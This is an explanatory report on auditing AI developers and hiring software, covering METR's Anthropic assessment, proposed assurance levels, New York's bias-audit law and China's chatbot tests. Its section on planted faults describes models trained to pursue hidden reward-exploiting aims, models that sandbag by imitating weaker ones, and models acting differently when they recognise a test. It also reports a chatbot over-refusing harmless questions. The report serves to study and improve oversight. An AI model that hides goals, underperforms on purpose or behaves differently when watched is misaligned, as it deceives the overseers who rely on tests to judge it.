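Anthropic let METR state its broadest conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether their findings depended on it. They listed the important evidence they could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly how much they are taking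 on trust, but they cannot check most of the reasoning. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic had access to the evidence and were still unsure how to interpret much of it.

Access did let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In August the company's public risk report acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but also called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but said those models might already have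 crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

A three-week test through an API and an eleven-week investigation can both reach a reassuring conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers would know how much work and how much trust lay behind each conclusion. Brundage and colleagues give their cost estimates "with very high uncertainty".

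| Level | Typical length | What auditors take on trust | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Most of what the company tells them | Any deliberate concealment; abilities that only skilled testers can draw out | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months | That the areas they sample are typical and the company is not actively deceiving them | Long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs | $1 million or more |
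| AAL-3, high | Several years | That monitoring works as intended and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Very little, beyond well-studied cryptography | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, secretly trains a fifth model with no safeguards. An AAL-1 auditor would accept the company's list of four models and test one of them. An AAL-2 auditor would rerun a sample of Larkfield's own tests, interview staff in several departments, and confirm that customers were using the same model she had examined. She could do all this without learning of the fifth model. AAL-3 auditors would track Larkfield's use of computing power and should notice a large amount unaccounted for.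 If Larkfield had tampered with the tracking system, only AAL-4 auditors, who also verify the hardware, could expect to catch it.

Even an audit of an honest developer can mislead people. The auditor may be right about the public model but miss a riskier version that only employees use, or the company may loosen a safety filter the week after the audit. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when people treat a finding about one part of a company as if it covered the whole. They want audit conclusions to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true.

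They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026. They counted METR's earlier review of an Anthropic report on sabotage among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's November assessment was closer to AAL-2 in its length and use of interviews. But it addressed one question, whereas an AAL-2 audit would examine company practices more broadly, and METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

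In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. AAL-3 depends on accounting for a company's computing power closely enough to reveal a secret training run, and nobody yet knows how to do this well. It also needs records that auditors can verify cryptographically, and an environment for studying a company's models and data without exposing them to theft. Anthropic and AISI have tried out one such environment, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

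The organisational demands are just as large. Under AAL-3, auditors would stay for years, have authority to examine anything, and be paid by someone other than the developer, and an oversight body would inspect their work. AAL-4 would add unannounced visits, several independent audit teams, and destructive tests on samples of hardware to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only if significant investment began soon. The deepest published assessments of 2026 fell well short of both levels.

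### Whether auditors find planted faults

Nobody knows how many faults an auditor has missed in a real model. Researchers get around this by planting a fault in a model and asking people to find it without telling them what it is.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known experiment of this kind, which was run at Anthropic. The researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, which was to get high scores from the reward model (the program that scores answers during training) by exploiting its flaws. The flaws were fictional. For example, the training documents described reward models as preferring recipes that contained chocolate, and the finished model would add chocolate where it did not belong. It also exploited flaws that were described in the documents but that it had never been rewarded for exploiting, so it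 had learned a general aim and not just a set of habits.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the hidden aim. The fourth could only send the model questions through an API, and failed. This suggests that access matters a great deal, but four teams and one model are a very small sample. The training data also openly described the flaws, which probably made access to it more useful than it would be for a fault that arose by accident.

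Anthropic later gave the same problem to AI agents. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that a single agent identified the hidden aim in 13% of attempts. When another agent combined the findings of many separate investigations, the success rate rose to 42%. Automation could ease the shortage of auditors, but at these rates agents would still miss the hidden aim more than half the time.

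Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a wider range of faults in *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Models that had learned their behaviour from documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from examples, which supports the doubt about the original game. Tools for examining a model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only questioned the model from outside. The original game therefore does not show that more access always produces a better audit, since auditors also need to know how to use that access.

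Deliberate underperformance has proved harder to detect. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at AISI in which one team trained five models, some of which hid their abilities under certain conditions. A second team could not reliably tell these models from the honest ones. Testing from outside failed because the deceptive models convincingly imitated a weaker model. Further training brought out their full abilities, sometimes after a single correct example. But it also improved some of the honest models, so a jump in performance did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. An auditor who is allowed to retrain a model can therefore better estimate what it can do, even if she cannot tell whether it was holding back.

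### Models that recognise a test

Tests are supposed to predict how a model will behave in ordinary use, and they do this less well if the model can tell it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models could tell records of tests from records of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

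Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in 2025 that models took fewer covert actions, such as breaking a rule and hiding it, when they believed they were being tested. The researchers showed this by altering the models' written reasoning about whether they were in a test and observing how the models' behaviour changed. The experiment used artificial situations and models that are now old, so the size of the effect may be different today.

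When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, one of its main doubts about the evidence was possible test awareness. This problem most directly affects tests of a model's tendencies. It can also affect tests of ability if a model has a reason to underperform, but completing a difficult task without cheating still shows that the model can do it. Auditors can reduce the problem by studying records of real use, which is another reason they need access to more than the model.

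### The false-assurance objection

Some critics argue that a clean report based on weak tests is worse than no report. Customers and officials who know they have only the developer's word may stop asking questions once they see a clean report, and the developer may release a model it would otherwise have held back. The experiments with planted faults partly support this argument, since a team with only API access can miss the fault.

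Financial auditors have faced a similar problem for decades. Brundage and colleagues describe an "expectations gap" between the public, which tends to think an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, and auditors, who promise much less. Qualifications also get lost as a finding spreads. AP (2026) summarised METR's November assessment as showing that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's estimate applied to well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

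Supporters of audits reply that the usual alternative, a company's report on itself, can also give false assurance. Anthropic's original account of its staff survey was more reassuring than the answers justified, and METR's review reduced confidence in that evidence. According to Brundage and colleagues, outside testing by AISI and CAISI has also found, before release, safety problems that developers then fixed.

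Even preparing for an outside review can expose mistakes. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its cybersecurity tests for cases in which a model had broken into a real system, and found three. SecurityWeek reports that the search missed a batch of records, which the company found in August while gathering material for METR's review. That batch contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic might eventually have found the records without the review.

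Auditors can also word their conclusions more carefully. "We found no evidence of this ability in three weeks of testing through an API" is much harder to misread than "the model is safe". When a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors do. Buck sees a drawback in this. A rating project called AI Lab Watch marked Google down on security because the company disclosed little, and some Google DeepMind employees then found the ratings less credible. But if auditors instead give their best guess, a company with something to hide is better off refusing access.

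The risk of false assurance is a strong objection to any law that lets a model pass on the basis of a weak test, because most people will see only that it passed. The objection is weaker against reports that state what the auditor did not examine, as METR's have done, though people may not read those parts.

### How many auditors there are, and what an audit costs

The exact number of qualified auditors is unknown because the field has not agreed on what qualifies someone. The best available estimate is still that of Brundage and colleagues, who put the number of full-time assessors at a few hundred. A broad audit would need experts on biology, cybersecurity, deceptive models and corporate governance.

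METR's eleven-week assessment at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks and addressed one question about one company. A few hundred people could carry out many assessments of that size, and there are only a handful of frontier developers. But an AAL-2 audit of everything that could go wrong at each developer, repeated as new models appear, would need far more people, and some of those with the right skills work for the developers.

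Money is less of an obstacle for the largest companies. For a developer at the $500 million revenue threshold in California and New York, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of annual revenue. Computing costs could push the price above the estimates in the table. METR used about $400,000 of free API credits in its short investigation at OpenAI, as much as some AAL-1 audits would cost in total.

Audits are also slow relative to the pace of development. METR needed two months to review one section of one risk report. An auditor who begins when a model is ready for release will either delay the release or finish after it. METR now thinks periodic assessments of each company are more promising than examining each model when it comes out.

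### The OpenAI dismissals

Outside evaluators working inside a company rely on its employees to explain what they are looking at. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. A few weeks before the dismissals, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.

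OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company gave no further details of the violations. It also told reporters that it had not abandoned its commitment to safety (NPR, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

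Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR, but had given him no details. He pointed out that talking to METR was his job. In the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny that they dealt with outsiders in ways that went beyond their roles. They write that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies for the investigation while it was under way, and that Korbak followed the policies as they stood at the time. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang's case did not involve evaluators. She had accidentally opened a sensitive email in an executive's inbox after asking the company to remove her access to it, and she reported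 the mistake within minutes.

The public evidence does not show who is right. The three have an interest in defending their conduct, and OpenAI has published nothing that would let outsiders check its account. The company may have had good reason to act, since promising evaluators access does not entitle every employee to share whatever he likes. But if the policies were unfinished, the staff working with METR could not have been sure what they were allowed to tell it.

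Korbak and colleagues fear that OpenAI will use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much narrower access. They asked the company to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. An audit that depends on staff interviews needs these rules, because employees who are afraid of losing their jobs will tell an auditor as little as they can.

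## New York City's audit law for hiring software

METR and similar groups examine frontier AI developers mostly by agreement. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required audits of much simpler software, programs that score or sort job applicants. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) calls it the first law to mandate bias audits of commercial algorithms. Few employers appear to have published an audit.

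### Who needs an audit

The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions at an office in the city, including remote jobs attached to a city office. They may use the tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The vendor that built the tool is not responsible for the audit, according to the official guidance in the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021).

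The statute covers software that "substantially assists or replaces" human judgment. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, narrowed this in its final rule. Software counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, such as a recruiter's.

Suppose a hospital decides whom to interview by giving a software score 40% of the weight, and a recruiter's rating and years of experience 30% each. The law requires an audit of the software. If the hospital raises the recruiter's rating to 40% and cuts experience to 20%, the law no longer requires one, although the software and its weight are the same.

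Auditors must not have helped develop or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. They do not need the city's approval.

### What the audit measures

The auditor calculates how often the software selects applicants of each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. Dividing a group's selection rate by the rate of the most selected group gives its impact ratio. The hospital's results might look like this:

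| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 400 | 200 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Asian | 200 | 96 | 48% | 0.96 |
| Hispanic | 250 | 110 | 44% | 0.88 |
| Black | 150 | 57 | 38% | 0.76 |

US employment regulators have long used a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The figure for Black applicants is below 0.8. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the hospital could publish the table and keep using the software, subject to other laws against discrimination.

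When software scores applicants without selecting any, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. That comparison may have little to do with how the employer uses the scores. If the hospital interviews only the top 5%, nearly everyone it interviews could be a man, but the audit would report a ratio of 1.00 as long as men and women were equally likely to score above the median. The law also doesn't require the audit to cover age or disability.

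The employer must post a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the rates and ratios, and the number of applicants whose race or sex is unknown. The auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Applicants who live in the city must get at least ten business days' notice that the employer uses such a tool, but the employer does not have to offer them an alternative.

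The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. An employer that used one unaudited tool every day for a year would owe at most just under $550,000, plus any fines for missing notices.

### Looking for the audits

In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues sent 155 Cornell University students to look for audits and notices from 391 employers. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on two job sites as a determined applicant might. The researchers then checked what the students had found, and Consumer Reports emailed employers to ask about anything the search had missed.

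The researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, they found 14 reports and 12 notices. Most of the employers came from a list of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the results are weak evidence about restaurants or warehouses. The researchers also added employers already known to have published audits to the pool they sampled from, which may have raised the count.

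An employer with no audit on its website has not necessarily broken the law. It might not use hiring software, or might use it in a way that the law's definition doesn't cover. It might also have ignored the law, or commissioned an audit and hidden the result. Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and outsiders had no way to check. Researchers can therefore count the employers that comply but not those that don't, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance."

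Only 9 of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. Most of the tools may have met the four-fifths rule, but auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail it. They also said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. A bad ratio could help an applicant sue, and a company's lawyers might consider that a bigger risk than the city's fines. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot prove this happened.

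A larger search found more bad results. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting 116 audits from 44 reports published by November 2024. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8, which shows that some employers did publish unfavourable numbers. The 53% figure is compatible with the earlier one because each audit contains many ratios.

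The audits were often poor evidence of whether a tool discriminated, because 83% of them lacked the race or sex of some applicants. If another 100 people had applied to the hospital without stating their race, and all of them were Hispanic and rejected, the selection rate for Hispanic applicants would fall from 44% to 31% and their impact ratio from 0.88 to 0.63. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 under this worst-case assumption. The share was 28% when they assumed that applicants with missing data had the same mix of race and sex as the others. Even the lower figure is a limit on what could be true, not an estimate of how many tools discriminate.

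The rules also let employers pool their data, so a company's audit may mostly cover other companies' applicants. When there is too little real data, auditors may use test data, for which the city set no requirements. At least one audit used applicant scores from a random number generator, so it could not show how the software treated real people.

### What auditors said about access to data

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts for *Auditing Work* (2024). Interviewees commonly complained that the law made employers responsible for the audits, while vendors often controlled the data. One auditor called the vendor the "only adversarial" party and had to be aggressive to get what the audit needed. Others said that non-disclosure agreements between employers and vendors had blocked access.

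Auditors who got the data had little guidance on which records to use. One said an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The city forbids guessing applicants' race or sex, but interviewees said the practice continued. One client with no data on sex had assumed that half its applicants were men because about half the US population is male.

*Auditing Work* also reports that some employers had another department of the same company do their audits, which the city's independence rule does not allow. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out, however, that the rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

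Auditors did see some benefits. One said the audits made clients document their AI systems and gave other staff a way to discuss them. An employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City but still used them elsewhere.

### The State Comptroller's review

The New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local government, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department enforcing the law mostly waited for complaints. It received two in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post from an IT company.

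Applicants had little chance of making a useful complaint. They rarely know whether software rejected them or how much weight the employer gave its score. Those who suspected a violation might not have reached the right office. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 hotline, 75% of their calls about hiring software never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

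The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as the auditor's independence, the data and how the company posted the results. Nobody has established that all 17 were actual violations. But the department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, so its count deserves less trust than the Comptroller's.

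Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller later concluded that the department could act without a complaint and rarely did. The statute supports the Comptroller, since it lets the city's lawyers go to court over a violation and does not require a complaint first. But it gives the department no explicit power to demand the internal records that would show whether an employer's use of a tool falls within the law's definition.

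The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and another in part. It promised to route complaints properly and review audits more carefully. It declined to study why so few people complained, set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these audits, report that the department cited limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The department would have been unlikely to see such evidence because it relied on a broken complaints system.

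Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner and more money and staff, and tells companies to expect the department to be more aggressive across its work.

### Which failures come from auditing itself

Better drafting could have prevented several of these problems. Wright and colleagues recommend that the law cover any system that produces a simple score or ranking of applicants, no matter how the employer says it uses the result. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to send every audit to the enforcing agency, which would publish them all in one place. Under the current law, some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, leaving no public record of the earlier results.

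Some of the loopholes were deliberate, though. Groves and colleagues found that software vendors had lobbied for narrower definitions, while civil society groups warned that employers would use the words "substantially assist" to declare themselves exempt. Other legislatures should expect similar lobbying. The law left out vendors, however, because a city has limited power over companies based elsewhere.

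Weak enforcement was a separate failure. The Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 companies more carefully and found many more potential violations of the law.

Some problems would remain even with a better statute and a diligent agency. Auditors would still need data that someone else controls, and would have to decide which data to use. Having to publish the results also gives companies a reason to avoid bad findings. A minimum impact ratio would give the audit consequences, but would increase the temptation to choose favourable data. Legal protection for employers that publish bad results might encourage honesty, but could take evidence away from victims of discrimination.

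### How much would recur with frontier developers

It should be much easier to tell which companies a frontier AI law covers than which ones New York's law covers, because only a handful of well-known companies, such as OpenAI, would meet thresholds for computing power and revenue. A regulator could check every covered company each year without waiting for complaints, and list all the audits on one web page.

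But developers could still decide whether individual models need an audit, much as New York employers decide whether the city's law applies before any auditor arrives. If a law required audits only of "substantially changed" models, Larkfield, the invented developer, could have kept its fourth model out of the audit by labelling it a minor update. A yearly audit of the whole company would let the auditor examine that label too.

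Relying on complaints would work even worse for frontier AI. Job applicants at least know when they have been rejected, but the public would not know that a developer had skipped a safety test on a model used only inside the company. Employees might know, but they could lose their jobs for reporting it. Complaints from victims would also come too late to prevent a catastrophe.

Auditors of frontier AI would usually have fewer parties to negotiate with than auditors of hiring software, because the developer holds most of the relevant records, but measurement would be harder. The city's law sets the formula for impact ratios, yet 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected contained at least one ratio above 1, which should be impossible when the most selected group is the comparison. Tests for dangerous capabilities have no agreed formula, and a regulator would have to compete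 with auditors and developers for the few people able to judge them.

New York's fines would also be too small for frontier developers. A developer that skipped a required audit for a whole year would owe at most about $550,000 at the city's rates, roughly what Brundage and colleagues expect a limited audit to cost.

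## China's compulsory safety tests for public chatbots

China's rules for chatbots set pass marks, and a company needs the regulator's acceptance before it opens a service to the public. The regulator had accepted more than 1,200 services by the end of October 2026. In New York, by contrast, an employer can publish a bad audit of its hiring software and keep using it.

### How a chatbot gets a filing number

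The legal basis for the tests is a set of interim measures on generative AI that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, issued with six other government bodies in July 2023. The measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They generally do not cover systems that a company uses only for its own staff or research, according to *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026), a guide from a firm that helps foreign companies with the filing.

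Article 17 of the measures requires a security assessment and a filing from any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this means nearly every public chatbot and image generator, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous writer who interviewed Chinese lawyers about the system in 2024.

The Guangzhou government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, sets out the steps. A company gets the forms from the CAC's provincial office and assesses its own model. It then submits a safety report, its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its rules for labelling training data. It also provides test accounts, some with its extra content filters and some without, so officials can see how the model itself behaves.

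Provincial officials review the documents and test the model. If they are not satisfied, the company changes the documents or the model and tries again. Once satisfied, the officials forward the application to the national CAC, which repeats the review and issues a filing number. A company that fails at the national stage has to file again. An app that only calls a model someone else has already filed goes through a lighter procedure, called registration, with the provincial office.

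Scholars disagree about whether "filing" is a formality. Bit Wise contrasts Angela Huyue Zhang, who reports lawyers' view that many firms merely register their assessments, with Matt Sheehan, who thinks regulators treat the process more like licensing. The procedure in Guangzhou supports Sheehan's view, since officials test each model before launch and can withhold its filing number until the model's behaviour changes. On the ladder of intervention, this is prior approval, which some US proposals would introduce for frontier models.

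### The questions and the pass marks

The current national standard took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a full translation as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard lists 31 risks in five groups and calls for companies to write at least 2,000 test questions covering all of them.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
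|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Breach of copyright, disclosure of trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, harm to health | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services such as medicine | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers | 20 |

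These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and the company decides how to distribute the other 870. It also needs a bank of at least 500 questions the model should refuse and another of at least 500 it should answer. The second bank covers subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes. The company has to update all three banks at least once a month.

Suppose a company in Guangzhou tests a new chatbot. An answer is acceptable if it contains none of the 31 risks.

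| Test | Questions sampled | Pass mark | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers, judged by people | 1,000 | At least 900 | 941 | 928 |
| Acceptable answers, judged by software | 1,000 | At least 900 | 957 | 940 |
| Refusals of questions it should refuse | 300 | At least 285 | 297 | 288 |
| Refusals of questions it should answer | 300 | No more than 15 | 42 | 11 |

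The chatbot fails on the first attempt because it is too cautious. It does well on the first three tests but refuses 14% of the questions it should answer, including harmless ones about Chinese history. The company retrains it to refuse less often, and it passes all four tests on the second attempt, though its scores on the first three are slightly worse. A company therefore can't pass with a chatbot that refuses to discuss China at all.

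The standard also bars companies from collecting training data from a source if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or "unhealthy", a category that covers the first 29 risks. In a manual check of at least 4,000 items of the collected data, at least 96% should be acceptable.

The standard, GB/T 45654-2025, is formally a recommendation, as the T in its number indicates, and its pass marks for refusals appear in an appendix of reference methods. It has force because it supports the filing process, and Sabio describes it as the technical baseline for assessments.

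Companies can test their own models under the standard, which does not require licensed auditors. It is also meant as a reference for regulators and third-party evaluators. Lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had outsourced some of its own testing, but did not say who did it. The standard's drafters included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, so some companies helped write the tests they take.

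A company that writes its own test questions can write easy ones. Official testing reduces this problem because the company doesn't know exactly what officials will ask. But companies can still prepare for the test without making the chatbot safer in general. The Wall Street Journal found that specialised agencies now help companies pass, according to a summary in Ben's Bites' *China's AI regulations, which require chatbots to pass a 2,000-question ideological test*.

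### How many pass, and how long it takes

China added 446 services to the national list in 2025, bringing the total to 748, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026 the total was 1,245, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Provincial offices had registered another 955 apps and functions that use filed models. Full filings therefore rose from about 37 a month in 2025 to about 50 a month in 2026. The list includes models that run on phones and models for a single industry, so most of these reviews are weak evidence of how officials would handle a frontier model.

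Beijing had 216 filed models in February 2026, and its officials said they had cut the average filing time to two months by guiding companies individually (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). Filing may take longer elsewhere. Sabio warns that no national processing time is guaranteed and that a full filing can take several months, particularly if the model needs repeated testing.

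Foreign companies can wait much longer to launch. Tate (2026), in *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China*, reported that Apple's AI system was still unavailable in mainland China in October 2026, nearly two years after its launch elsewhere. The CAC had listed an on-device version as filed in July. Testing may not explain all of the delay, because foreign companies may also need to apply through a Chinese entity, host the service locally and use a model that regulators already accept.

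Nobody outside the government knows how many applications fail, because the CAC publishes only the successful ones. One lawyer told Bit Wise that it was not really possible to fail, since a company could always adjust its model and try again. Some companies might keep trying for a long time. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36Kr counted 305 models in China, about 45% of which had completed a filing. The remaining 55% is not a refusal rate, because 60 of the 305 models came from academic institutions that may never have wanted to offer them to the public.

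Some companies skip the process. In the first stage of a 2026 enforcement campaign, the authorities dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly digest. The campaign targeted unsafe training data and poor labelling as well as missing filings, so the figure does not show how many products lacked a filing. Penalties can include suspending an AI function or taking down an app. CSET doubts that China can enforce the stricter parts of the standard when competition is fierce and companies update their models quickly.

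Even with those gaps, China has shown that a government can put hundreds of AI services a year through numerical tests before release. In 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling to keep up with applications, but it has since accepted them faster. It may have added staff, improved its procedures, or made its reviews less thorough.

The tests suit this scale because they take few resources. A tester asks a chatbot a few thousand questions, and people or software classify the answers. Laboratory trials of whether a model helps with biological weapons, like the one Anthropic supported, are much slower and harder to interpret.

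### What the tests measure

The standard fixes the subjects of 1,130 questions, and about three-quarters of these (850) fall in its first two groups, core values and discrimination. These are also the only groups that the bank of questions to refuse has to cover. The first group includes violence and pornography as well as political content. But according to Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024), which cites the Wall Street Journal, roughly half the questions companies submitted for refusal under the earlier rules concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

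The controls seem to achieve their political purpose. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of three Chinese chatbots, using accounts set to New York and questions in simplified Chinese. All three followed the government's official line on sensitive subjects. The test cannot show how much of this was due to the pre-release exam rather than filtered training data or real-time censorship.

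Catastrophic risk gets much less attention. The list of 31 risks does not mention weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or loss of human control over AI. A company could include a question about nerve gas under terrorism or "other content prohibited by laws", but the standard does not require one. It does tell companies to look for security flaws and backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour), but it has no test of how much a model could help an attacker or whether the model tries to deceive its developers.

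In April 2026, the CAC and four other departments issued separate measures on AI services that imitate human companions (GMT8 Press, *State Internet Information Office and four other departments*, 2026). The measures took effect in July. China's economic planning agency said that month that it would speed up work on a general AI law, according to Merits & Tree.

A government could borrow the Chinese method and write 500 questions about biological weapons, but it would need much stricter pass marks. If a model gave a dangerous answer in a random 5% of attempts, someone who tried twenty times would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one. An occasional bad answer may be tolerable when the risk is an offensive remark, but a single useful answer might be enough for someone building a weapon. Even a perfect score would show only that the model refuses familiar questions, not what it can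 do once someone gets around its safeguards.

The filing system also starts too late to address some risks that concern Western regulators. A Chinese developer could train a dangerous model and use it internally without filing it, because the interim measures apply only to public services.

### Would binding rules in the West hand China the lead?

A common rule keeps careful developers from losing ground to rivals only if those rivals must follow it too. An American law would bind OpenAI and Google but could not make a developer in China delay training a model. Opponents therefore fear that binding rules would slow the more cautious countries and leave the most capable systems, with their military uses, to an authoritarian government.

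Two developments strengthen this argument. AI now speeds up AI research, so a country that falls a few months behind may find it harder to catch up. Customers can also switch to Chinese models with downloadable weights, whose safeguards users can remove. A strict Western law might therefore move people from supervised models to unsupervised ones, making the world less safe even by the standards of the law's supporters.

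How much an audit rule would reduce the American lead depends on what it delays. Suppose the lead is six months and each audit takes two months. If Larkfield, the invented developer, has to wait for an audit before each release but can train its next model in the meantime, its lead in public products shrinks to four months and stays there. If it has to wait for an audit before each training run, the delays add up and the lead is gone after three models. Yearly audits of the whole company need not delay releases or training runs.

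The usual reply is that China regulates too. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes an earlier "Go-Go Era" of heavy state investment and minimal regulation, but the government later decided that political control was worth some drawbacks. It made that decision even as it saw AI as crucial to its economic and military future, according to a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Magzter. The Journal had warned in 2024 that these controls could hold back Chinese companies even as state support helped them gain on American ones, as quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*.

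This reply rebuts the claim that China leaves its developers alone, but it doesn't show that China would match a Western rule on catastrophic risk. China's tests mostly concern content and don't restrict internal development, so they may delay a chatbot's launch without slowing the research behind it.

Others reply that computing power matters more than regulation. Training frontier models takes huge numbers of advanced chips, and US export controls limit which ones Chinese companies can buy. An audit costs very little compared with those chips. This reply answers the objection about cost better than the one about delay, because a company with more chips still has to wait for the auditor to finish.

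Security rules could even help a company keep its lead. A thief who copies a model's weights gets the benefit of the training without paying for it. A binding security standard would slow rivals more than it slowed the company, provided that spies could not gain access through the auditors.

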